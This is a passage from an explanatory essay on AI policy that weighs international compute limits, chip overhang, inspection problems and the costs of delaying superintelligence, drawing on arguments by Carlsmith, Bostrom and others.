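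Governments could keep lowering the amount of computing power they allow. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, they would have to lower the limit eightfold in two years and about 33,000-fold in ten. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years this way, but doubts that it would work for decades. Slow methods of raising human intelligence may therefore need a longer halt than anyone can enforce.

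A halt could also create the kind of overhang Christiano warned about, if companies keep making chips. If the world's supply of AI chips doubled every year, a five-year halt would leave developers with 32 times the computing power they had at the start. If they then suddenly resumed racing, they would lose some of the time the halt had gained. Approving development in stages would reduce this danger, as long as the limits stayed in force after the halt.

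Agreeing on those stages would be difficult because inspectors would need to see how a new AI works to judge whether it is safe. If some inspectors came from a rival country, its government might learn enough to catch up. Plan A avoids this by making the research public, but the leading country would have to give up its secrets.

Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Alexander argues that if the race continues, stopping could waste a careful company's chance to use its lead well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it can also slow China down in other ways. China's progress still limits how much time this allows.

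### What delay costs

People who would have lived longer with help from a safe superintelligence may die waiting for it. In a 2026 paper that Carlsmith discusses, Bostrom argues that if only people alive today count, a pause of more than a few years is usually too long. This can be true even if the risk from AI starts at 99%, because the benefit of waiting another year depends on how much that year lowers the risk.

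Carlsmith estimates that the average person has about a 0.75% chance of dying in a given year, and that a non-AI catastrophe, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, has about a 0.1% chance of ending humanity's future in that year. If superintelligence would remove those dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from AI by more than the relevant figure. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 30% and each year of research halves it. Someone who cares only about people now alive should then wait five years, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should wait eight.

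Carlsmith places a lot of weight on future generations and supports a delay of at least a few years. But he worries that enforcing an international halt could give one country or organization too much power, and that a badly designed halt could help authoritarian governments overtake democracies.

The calculations above assume that every year of research lowers the risk. If alignment depends on a theory that takes 25 years to develop, the risk might hardly fall until the theory is finished. Over those 25 years, the background risks add up to about 17% for the average person now alive and 2.5% for humanity's future. The halt would be worthwhile if the finished theory lowered the risk from AI by more than these background risks, but anyone who reviewed it after five years would see the harm from waiting and almost none of the benefit.
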